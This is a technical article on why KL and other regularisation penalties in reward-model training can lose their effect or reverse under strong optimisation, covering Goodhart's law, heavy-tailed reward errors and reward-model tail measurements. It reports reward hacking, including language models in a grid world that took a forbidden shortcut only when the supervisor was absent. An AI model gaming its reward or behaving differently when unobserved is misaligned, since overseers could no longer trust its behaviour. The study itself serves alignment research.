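# Regularisation penalties whose effect reverses under strong optimisation pressure

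## What a penalty does and what counts as a reversal

A regularisation penalty is a term that developers subtract from a training objective to discourage something they do not want, such as very large parameters, outputs unlike those of an earlier model, or behaviour that a monitor has flagged. Training then pushes the system towards a high score and a low penalty at once. Many penalties help while this optimisation pressure is weak. As it grows, some stop helping, and a few reverse, which means that they start to make the system worse than it would have been without them. A reversal is easy to miss because a trial on a small model or a short training run may show only the benefit.

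### The penalised objective

Developers can seldom write down exactly what they want. They train instead on a proxy reward, a score that measures the true value of an output imperfectly. It might come from a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, or from a count of passed software tests. What they train is a policy, π, a learned rule that gives each possible output a probability. With a penalty Ω and a penalty weight λ, training seeks the policy that maximises

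$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\lambda\,\Omega(\pi),$$

the average proxy reward of the policy's outputs minus λ times the penalty. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write machine learning in general in this shape, with the signs flipped so that training minimises the whole. They add that with unlimited data and computation the regulariser would be unnecessary. That is right for a penalty against overfitting. A penalty against cheating has another job, since the proxy reward is wrong in places and more computation only finds those places sooner.

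For language models the usual penalty is a distance from a reference policy, the earlier model from which developers do not want the new one to stray. The standard distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities and averages it over the outputs of one of them. Which one makes a difference:

$$\text{reverse: } \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}\qquad \text{forward: } \sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

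Suppose there are only two outputs, A and B. The reference policy gives A 99% and B 1%, and training moves the new policy to 50% each. The reverse KL is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), about 1.61. The forward KL is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5), about 0.64. If the reference policy instead gives each output 50% and the new policy moves to 99% and 1%, the reverse KL is about 0.64 and the forward KL about 1.61. So the reverse KL heavily penalises making a rare output common, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also explains, while the forward KL does the same for neglecting an output that the reference policy often gave. If the new policy in the second case drops B altogether, the reverse KL is only ln 2, about 0.69, while the forward KL is infinite. Training from human feedback mostly uses the reverse KL, so it only modestly penalises losing things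 the earlier model could do.

The objective with a reverse KL penalty has an exact solution. Writing β for the weight, as is customary for KL penalties, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

At the optimum, each output's probability is proportional to its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If A has a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, the optimum raises B from 1% under the reference policy to 2.7% at β = 1, and to 99.6% at β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gain in expected reward at the optimum is β times the sum of the KL divergences, taken in both directions, between the optimum and the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the gain in this example is 0.1 × (4.56 + 5.30), or 0.99.

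The same exponential applies to errors in the proxy reward. If two outputs are equally good but the proxy overrates one by 0.5, the optimum favours the overrated one by a factor of 1.6 at β = 1 and of 148 at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take this to be why a small β encourages reward hacking when the reward is flawed. Reward hacking means pursuing a high score without the value that the score is meant to measure.

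### Measures of optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly training, or a search over outputs, optimises for the objective. Researchers measure it by training steps, KL distance from the starting model, the number of samples searched, or model capability. These measures all rise as optimisation gets stronger, but at different rates, so a curve plotted against one can look quite different when plotted against another.

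Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example of the problem. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. A common formula gives its KL distance from that policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows without limit as n increases. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound, and give a case where it greatly overestimates the distance. If there are two equally likely outcomes with different rewards, the better one is chosen with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and the KL distance never exceeds log 2. With a thousand samples, the formula gives 5.9, but the actual distance is 0.69, almost the same as with ten samples.

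KL distance is no better for comparing methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they knew the true value exactly, and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. KL grew roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n sampling and roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance both to improve the policy and to make it worse. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found a difference between methods. At equal KL, best-of-n came close to the greatest reward gain mathematically possible, while PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, reached only a fraction of it. Gao and colleagues explain that a policy can drift a long way in directions unrelated to reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change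 can alter behaviour a great deal. They found the proxy score a better common scale, though reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher true value than best-of-n on that scale.

Training steps are also a flawed measure, because the size of a step differs between algorithms. GRPO scores each answer by how far its reward is from its group's average. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces those distances with evenly spaced ranks. By the paper's formula, with eight answers per prompt, this makes the mean square of the random part of each update about 1.7 times as large, and KL rises more steeply per step.

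Then there is capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, an Atari game and blood-glucose control, and varied four things that make an agent stronger:

| What they increased | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (several simulations) | rose | often fell, sometimes suddenly |
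| Training steps (Atari) | rose | rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of actions (traffic) | roughly constant | fell |
| Quality of observations (epidemic) | no clear change | tended to fall slightly |

The proxy reward alone would have shown no sign of a problem in the last two rows. The true value fell on five of the nine proxies, including a traffic reward that penalised lane changes too lightly. Larger policies do not always do worse, however. When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the true value peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between proxy and true score was nearly the same. Their experiment varied the policy against a learned reward model, while Pan and colleagues used hand-written rewards with loopholes that a small agent could not exploit. The hand-written rewards are the more worrying case for penalties, because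 a penalty can also have a loophole that only a strong system can exploit.

### The effect of a penalty

Fix the penalty and its weight, and let s be the optimisation pressure. The effect of the penalty at s is the true value with it minus the true value without it:

$$\Delta(s)=V(\pi_{\lambda,s})-V(\pi_{0,s}).$$

Both terms of Δ are measured at the same pressure, so estimating it takes a pair of runs at that pressure. If Δ is positive at low pressure, a fall to zero at high pressure is a *loss of effect*, and a change to a negative value is a *reversal*.

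The true value can fall even while the penalty is helping, so a fall does not establish a reversal. Suppose that long training lowers the true value from 5 to 2 with the penalty and from 5 to 1 without it. The system got worse, but the penalty still helped. Most published curves of overoptimisation show only that the true value rises and then declines, which is evidence about the proxy reward. Finding the sign of Δ also requires a training run without the penalty.

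The choice of s can also change the conclusion. When Gao and colleagues varied the weight of a KL penalty, the true value depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore had no measurable effect when runs were compared at equal KL distance, but it did at equal numbers of training steps, because the penalised policy had moved less. Gao and colleagues liken this to stopping early. Stopping early helps if the unpenalised run has already passed its peak and hurts if it has not. They warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings, but a claim that a penalty "stopped working" still means little without a stated scale.

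*Over-regularisation* is harm from a penalty weight set too high, and it can occur at any optimisation pressure. For example, the loss ½(w − 3)² is lowest at w = 3. Adding a penalty of (α/2)w², with weight α, moves the minimum to 3/(1 + α), which is about 2.7 at α = 0.1 and only 1 at α = 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the general case, in which the penalty makes the solution less sensitive to individual training examples but also biases it towards zero, and this bias grows with the weight. *OThink-MR1* (2025), on training models to reason about images and text, reports that a large KL weight seems to restrict exploration early in training and leave performance suboptimal, while a small one permits drastic changes later. Reducing the weight fixes over-regularisation but may not fix a reversal.

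Some harm from penalties fits neither description neatly. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's preference from data that shows no sign of it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that large adapters (add-on weights that adjust a model) acquired such a bias much more readily under a penalty on the size of their weights. With a tuned penalty, an adapter of rank 256 acquired a preference for cats about as strong as, or stronger than, that of an unpenalised adapter of rank 8. In another set-up, a larger weight on the KL penalty increased the transfer for adapters of every size. A developer who added these penalties for safety would strengthen the bias instead. But the experiments varied only the penalty and the size of the adapter, so they do not show a reversal, in which the same penalty first reduces the bias and then increases it as optimisation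 pressure rises.

### A worked example

A reversal can occur with only three options: the system does its task honestly, takes an open shortcut that the penalty catches, or takes a rarer shortcut that the penalty misses. The penalty's weight in this example is 1.5.

| Option | Proxy reward | Penalty reading | Penalised score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Open shortcut | 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
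| Rarer shortcut | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | −1 |

A weak search finds only the honest option and the open shortcut. Adding the penalty changes its choice from the shortcut, which has a true value of 0, to the honest option, which has a true value of 1, so the penalty's effect is +1.

A strong search finds all three options. Without the penalty, it still picks the open shortcut, because 2.0 beats 1.8, and the true value is still 0. With the penalty, it picks the rarer shortcut, whose true value is −1, so the effect of the penalty is now −1. The same penalty lowers the open shortcut's score in both searches, but in the strong search the option picked instead has a lower true value than the open shortcut.

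Raising the weight from 1.5, even to 50, does not help, because the penalty reads 0 on the rarer shortcut and the weighted penalty there stays at 0. Any weight above 1 gives the same reversal. Between 0.2 and 1, the penalty does nothing under weak search and does harm under strong search. Below 0.2, it changes nothing under either. Correcting the reading on the rarer shortcut to 1 would help, because strong search would then choose the honest option and the effect would stay at +1. If the rarer shortcut instead had a true value of 0, like the open one, the penalty would lose its effect under strong search but the effect would not reverse.

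To show over-regularisation, the example needs a fourth option, a better honest method whose proxy reward and true value are both 1.4 and on which the penalty gives a small false reading of 0.2. The search is weak again. At a weight of 1.5, the method's penalised score is 1.1 and the system chooses it. Raising the weight to 3 without strengthening the search lowers the score to 0.8, so the system falls back on the plain honest option and loses 0.4 of true value.

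The switch becomes gradual when each option has some probability of being produced. In this version of the three-option example, a reference policy produces the honest option 79.9% of the time, the open shortcut 20% and the rarer shortcut 0.1%. Best-of-n sampling selects on the penalised score, and the comparison run selects on the proxy reward alone.

| Samples searched | True value with penalty | True value without | Effect |
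|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.10 | +0.88 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.00 | +0.81 |
| 1,000 | −0.26 | 0.00 | −0.26 |
| 10,000 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The penalty's effect changes sign at 693 samples, where the search has a 50% chance of having found the rarer shortcut. A developer who tested the penalty at 10 and at 100 samples would get good results both times, though slightly weaker ones at 100.

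### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When a central bank targets one kind of money, people shift to another. When a school teaches to an exam, the marks become less informative about its pupils. Both measures tracked their goals well when nobody was targeting them.

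Goodhart's law does not specify how much harm optimising a measure can do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ. It models optimisation pressure by keeping only the options in the top share α of M, and examines how the correlation between M and G among them changes as α shrinks. In the weak form of the law, the correlation goes to zero and further optimisation is useless; in the strong form, it turns negative and further optimisation is harmful. Both can occur even when M and G are highly correlated at the start. Which one occurs depends largely on whether the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. In the paper's most cautionary estimate, a measure with a correlation of 0.99 can become counterproductive once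 selection keeps fewer than about 14% of the options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and look at the expected goal as well as the correlation. They call the law strong only if pushing the measure up drives the goal to its minimum, weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and benign if the correlation fades but the goal still reaches its maximum. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the expected goal rises, falls sharply, and settles where it would have been with no selection. This case is strong by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition but weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's. The earlier definition is more useful for deciding when to stop training, since the fall does damage wherever it ends.

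Optimisation pressure can come from an agent's capability as well as from selection. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that pursue a fixed reward defined on outcomes. It proves that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe, random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The theorem still applies if the reward includes a penalty on outcomes, because reward minus penalty is also a fixed reward on outcomes. It does not cover a KL penalty, which depends on the policy's probabilities rather than on outcomes.

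Researchers disagree about how often the strong form occurs in practice. Maier and colleagues call it a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy or find the breaking point in advance. This justifies caution, but it doesn't establish how often the strong form occurs, because the theorems they rely on cover only particular families of distributions. The experiments do show that the decline is real. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it even in direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model.

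Strong Goodhart means that the true value under one objective is worse at high pressure than at lower pressure, while a reversal depends on comparing the objectives with and without the penalty at the same pressure. In the worked example, the true value under the penalised objective falls from 1 to −1 as the search widens, which is a strong Goodhart effect. It is also a reversal because the true value under the unpenalised objective stays at 0, so the penalty helps at first and then does harm. If the unpenalised value had fallen to −2, the penalty would still have helped.

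### A penalty is also a measure

Developers add penalties because they distrust the proxy reward, but the penalty is a second proxy. It stands for harm, or drift, or cheating, and it reads some cases wrongly. Let h be the harm in an output and m the part of it that the penalty misses, so that the reading is h − m. The penalised score is then

$$\hat r-\lambda(h-m)=\hat r-\lambda h+\lambda m.$$

The last term rewards harm that the penalty misses, in proportion to the weight λ. Raising λ penalises detected harm more, but it also proportionally increases the advantage of an output whose harm is undetected over one whose harm is detected. This matters only if the search can find outputs with a large m, which depends on the optimisation pressure.

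KL has an exact definition, but a KL penalty may still miss the kind of change that developers care about. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives two reasons. Policies at the same KL distance can behave in radically different ways. Developers also estimate KL from a limited sample in practice, so an optimiser can exploit errors in the estimate. In the paper's experiments, there were large differences in response length that the estimated KL did not reflect. Best-of-n sampling avoids the estimation problem because it never optimises against the estimate.

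*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models trained with GRPO in a small grid world called Absent Supervisor. The short path to the goal crosses a forbidden region, and the agent is penalised for crossing only when a supervisor is present. The models soon found the short path and took it when the supervisor was away, and training reinforced the habit because it earned more reward than exploring. The penalty had no effect in those cases because it wasn't applied, even though crossing was still forbidden. This would count as a reversal only if the models ended up behaving worse than models trained with no penalty at all.

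## KL penalties when reward errors have heavy tails

How well a KL penalty limits the exploitation of a flawed proxy reward depends on how rare the reward's largest errors are under the reference policy. If the probability of an error above x falls at least as fast as some exponential, the errors are light-tailed, and a small KL distance limits how much reward they can add. A small KL distance sets no such limit on heavy-tailed errors, such as those that follow a power law.

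### The best policy, and when it exists

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty follows from putting the reward and the penalty under one sum:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[\hat r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right does not add up to 1 over all outputs, so it is not yet a policy. Dividing it by its sum, $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$, gives the policy π*, and the objective becomes

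$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical policies, so π* has the highest penalised score, β log Z.

Z is the average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, and it may be infinite. For normally distributed rewards it is finite at every β. For rewards whose tail falls like e⁻ˣ, it is finite only when β is above 1. For heavy-tailed rewards it is infinite at every β, because the exponential grows faster than the probabilities shrink. The penalised objective then has no upper bound, however large the penalty weight.

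### The catastrophic Goodhart theorems

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out what such policies look like. They write the proxy reward as the true value V plus an error X.

Their first theorem is about distributions of numbers. Take any heavy-tailed distribution Q, any target M, and any tolerance ε. There is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL distance from Q is below ε. To construct it, choose a distant threshold t, scale up everything above t until it has total probability c/t, and scale down the rest to compensate. Values above t are worth at least t each, so the mean rises by about c or more. The KL cost is roughly

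$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr_Q(x>t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed Q, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold moves out.

The second theorem, by contrast, shows that if Q is light-tailed, a limit on a distribution's KL distance from Q also limits that distribution's mean, which approaches Q's mean as the distance goes to zero.

The third theorem extends the first to language models. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues therefore scale each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then derive the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original policies is no larger than that between their reward distributions.

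Together, these results give the one the paper is named after. If the true value is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but a true value no higher than before training. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation doesn't increase the true value, which is milder than the word suggests.

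Two further theorems concern selection without a KL penalty, which keeps only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold. Both require the error to be independent of the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value of the outputs that pass returns to its level before selection, because a very large sum of true value and error usually comes from an extreme error rather than a high true value. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper bound, the average true value rises without limit.

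Heavy-tailed errors therefore make strong selection ineffective even without a KL penalty. In the independent case, the penalised and unpenalised systems can both end up near the reference policy's true value, in which case the penalty's effect has disappeared rather than reversed.

### An example with a power law

Suppose the probability of an error above t is t⁻³, for t of 1 or more. The average error above t is then 1.5t. Raising the probability of errors above t to 10/t adds about 10/t × 1.5t, or 15, to the expected reward, whatever the value of t. The KL penalty for this change, however, varies greatly with t. The last column gives the penalty for the same change if the probability of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ, in which case the change would add about 10 to the expected reward.

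| Threshold t | New probability | Reward gained | KL cost (nats) | KL cost, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 14.9 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 15.0 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

A nat is the unit of KL distance when the logarithms are natural. At t = 10,000, the move raises the probability of the region from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³, a factor of a billion. The KL distance is only about 0.02 nats because the natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, and this is multiplied by the region's new probability of 10⁻³.

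A larger penalty weight does not help much. At t = 1,000,000, even β = 1,000 reduces the gain of 15 by only about 0.3, and a still larger β only moves the policy to a more distant threshold. The true value hardly changes. If it is normally distributed, shifting its mean by δ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/2 nats, so a policy with a divergence of 0.0003 nats can shift the mean by at most about 0.024 standard deviations in either direction.

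The tail does not have to be a power law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers n values whose tail falls like exp(−x^θ), with θ below 1. A rule picks the largest value with probability proportional to 1/log n and otherwise picks at random. As n grows, the average value picked grows without limit, while the mutual information between the choice and the values, which is a KL divergence, stays bounded.

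Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL distance near a target. Kwa and colleagues think the true value would probably end near its starting level in this case too. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how severely. Improving quality and hacking both increase the KL distance, so a cap on that distance forces a trade-off between them. Once hacks are severe enough, the system loses the least reward by giving up quality.

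In the power-law example, suppose the KL cap is 0.5 nats and the true value is normal, with a standard deviation of 1, and independent of the error. A policy that used all 0.5 nats to improve quality would raise the true value by 1. If it can also make errors above 10 more common, the split between quality and error that maximises proxy reward raises the true value by only 0.36. If it can make errors above 1,000,000 more common, the true value rises by only 0.000025. This is as close as the independent case comes to a penalty doing harm, since without a cap the policy would not have to choose between quality and error. It isn't a reversal, because the cap did no good at low pressure either.

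### Light-tailed errors and independence

Kwa and colleagues' positive result assumes that V and X are independent and light-tailed, and that V has no upper bound. Under those conditions, the true value of the best policy rises without limit as β goes to zero. There is a short way to see why. The best policy reweights outputs by e^((V+X)/β), which is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the second factor has no influence on the distribution of V. The true value ends up exactly where it would have been if the proxy reward had contained no error at all. If V is normal with variance σ² and a mean of 0 under the reference policy, its new average is σ²/β. (The limit requires that a best policy exist at every small β, which holds for normal tails but not for exponential ones.)

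This is good news about the reward, but it is little evidence that the penalty helps. When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the penalty only holds the true value down, because there is no reward hacking to prevent, and it cannot prevent reward hacking when errors are heavy-tailed. If KL penalties do prevent reward hacking in practice, they most likely do so when errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL term alone cannot explain why training from human feedback has worked as well as it has. They also suspect that dependence caused the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

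Even seemingly mild dependence between the error and the true value can spoil the positive result. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is standard normal. Outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all others get no error. The proxy is right on average at every level of true value, and nothing in the example is heavy-tailed. Yet nearly all the very high scores belong to outputs with true values between −1 and 1 and large positive errors. Outputs that score above 1 have an average true value of about 0.74, and those that score above 4 average about 0.32. Kwa and colleagues state that the average tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, because outputs in that range with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to pass, but they are right that the average does not grow without limit.

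Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse two kinds of dependence, again by selecting above a rising threshold m. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. The average goal among the outputs that pass grows like

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the goal rises by 0.67 for each unit increase in the threshold if c = 0, by 0.62 if c = 0.3, and by 0.78 if c = −0.3. Negative covariance helps because an output with a negative error needs a higher true value to pass the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that assumption, a + c can be negative and the goal can fall. With a KL penalty, the best policy's average goal is (a + c)/β if both averages start at 0, so a + c must again be positive for the goal to rise. If a + c is negative, the proxy and the goal are negatively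 correlated from the start, and an early trial should reveal this.

Their second case is worse. The goal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the error has a power-law tail whose large values occur mostly when the goal is low. If the probability of an error above x is x⁻ᵏ, the average goal among outputs above the threshold m falls like m⁻ᵏ. At a threshold of 100, that is about 0.0001 for k = 2 and 0.000001 for k = 3. The lighter tail (k = 3) therefore lowers the average goal more, which is the opposite of what happens with independent errors. Both cases assume one particular form of dependence, so they show that the tail alone does not determine the outcome, but they don't show which outcome is typical.

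A policy with a low KL distance would lose little true value in the second case. Moving a probability of 10/t onto worthless outputs lowers true value by at most about 10/t, since the goal cannot go below zero. The loss can be much larger if harm itself is heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error depends on the goal and the expected goal falls without limit as selection tightens, even though the error averages zero at every value of the goal. Kwa and colleagues' first theorem also applies to harm. If the harm in the reference policy's outputs has a heavy tail, and the proxy overrates the worst of them enough, a policy can have a very high proxy reward and an arbitrarily low true value at almost no KL distance. Even that would not show that the penalty's effect reverses, because a policy trained without the penalty could do just as badly.

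### Tail measurements on reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model built on Pythia. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B, a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

To judge the tails, Kwa and colleagues plotted the scores against normal and exponential distributions and used the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest values to the (k+1)th largest. For a tail of t⁻ᵃ, the estimate settles near 1/a as k varies. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores on Llama's texts, for which the Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because there was one outlier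 and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 for some values of k, as a t⁻⁵ tail would produce, but fluctuated for others. Kwa and colleagues judged this consistent with light tails.

Sampling cannot reach the outputs that matter most, because the policies in the table exploit errors with a probability of one in a million or less, and the largest of 30,000 draws from a t⁻³ tail is typically around 30. So Kwa and colleagues also ran an adversarial search, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 iterations, the best input scored only 2.24 on Starling, and Llama's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that produced this input 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in reward with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With the same KL divergence, a policy could produce only the best 1.6 in a million of Llama's ordinary outputs, which would gain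 far more. The search found no sign of a heavy tail, but it covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the reward rather than the error, although a light-tailed reward would be unusual if the error were heavy-tailed.

Later work has not overturned this for ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues describe widely used open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they had to make the tails heavier artificially for their main experiments. The result was different in an adversarial test, where they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to find token sequences that Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 reward model with 8 billion parameters, would overrate. The reward model received only the response, not the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became clearly heavier than normal, while the score from a separate reward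 model rose and then fell.

That is a warning, but it does not show that the theorems' conditions hold. A tail can be heavier than a normal distribution's and still be light, as an exponential tail is. These rewards also came from the policy after it was trained for the attack, whereas the theorems depend on the tail under the reference policy.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates reward tails separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and finds everything from light to heavy. But it scales rewards to between 0 and 1, and calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. Heavy tails in this sense matter for choosing among samples, which is the paper's subject, but they cannot produce catastrophic Goodhart because no response can score above 1.

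Any such estimate needs care. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tails of toxicity scores for the outputs of four language models and came across three ways to get a false result:

- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index (zero for an exponential tail, positive for a power law) by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009.
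- A classifier whose scores cannot exceed 1 gave apparent indices of 0.9 to 1.2. On an unbounded scale, they fell to between −0.18 and 0.
- One pair of models seemed to differ at one of five cut-offs for where the tail begins, and at none of the others.

Zhou's formula requires about 1,570 values beyond the cut-off to detect a difference of 0.10 between two tail indices, or about 31,400 prompts if the cut-off is the top 5%. By the same theory, the 800 texts in the top 5% of Kwa and colleagues' 16,000 Llama texts give a standard error of roughly 0.035. That is small enough to distinguish a t⁻³ tail (an index of 0.33) from a light one, but not a t⁻²⁰ tail (0.05), and it assumes that the tail keeps its shape further out. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether a fitted tail stays stable across cut-offs, but finds their conclusion consistent with the corrected toxicity results.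 Their rewards had no upper limit, so the problem with bounded scores does not affect them.

### What training finds

The theorems show that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training reaches them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in practice the reward and the KL distance would more likely both grow, so the true value could rise too. Reinforcement learning learns from the outputs it samples, and it will almost never sample one with a probability of 10⁻¹². Training therefore needs a path of smaller errors that leads to such an output.

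In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with PPO on a proxy reward that the policy could increase gradually by writing "the" more often. The proxy was a reward model's score, which they treated as the true value, plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL weight automatically to keep the KL divergence near 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the model wrote "the" over and over, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

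They also ran best-of-n on synthetic numbers, with n up to 65,536. The true value had twice the standard deviation of the error, except where the error's variance was infinite. With normal errors, the true value kept rising as n grew. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then fell in all six combinations they tried. The fall usually began at around 100 to 1,000 samples, but in one case it began only near the end of the range. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, the true value never improved noticeably.

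Zhang and colleagues made the tail heavier by raising the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which didn't change which answers the reward model preferred. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL penalty at β = 1, and used a stronger reward model, not used in training, to measure true value. The stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Penalties that grow faster with the ratio of the two policies' probabilities avoided the collapse.

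Both training experiments kept a penalty on throughout, so neither can establish a reversal.

### Bounded rewards

Bounding the reward removes the problem. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a KL distance of d can change the expected reward by at most √(d/2), which is about 0.012 when d is 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that clipping the reward would have prevented the runaway "the" count. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1.

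The bound has to apply to each output's reward, because Kwa and colleagues show that bounding only the average makes the problem worse. Once the average is high enough, more reward adds almost nothing to the objective, and the best remaining way to improve the objective is to reduce the KL distance. That favours rare, extreme hacks over real improvements, so the true value returns to its starting level.

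Clipping can also introduce error when extreme rewards are accurate. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one if both exceed the clipping limit.

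## What KL penalties leave unchecked in long training runs

A KL penalty can fail in a long training run even when the reward has no heavy-tailed errors. It limits only the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which can stay small even if the policy loses most of the reference policy's ways of solving a problem.

### The gold-reward experiment

The best-known measurements are still those of Gao and colleagues, whose fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. It had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which they trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As reinforcement learning moved a policy away from its starting point, the gold score closely followed the curve

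$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

with a and b fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, and so a later peak.

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold score followed the same curve as without one, which is why they liken the penalty to stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance but not the gold score. The extra proxy reward was therefore all error, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

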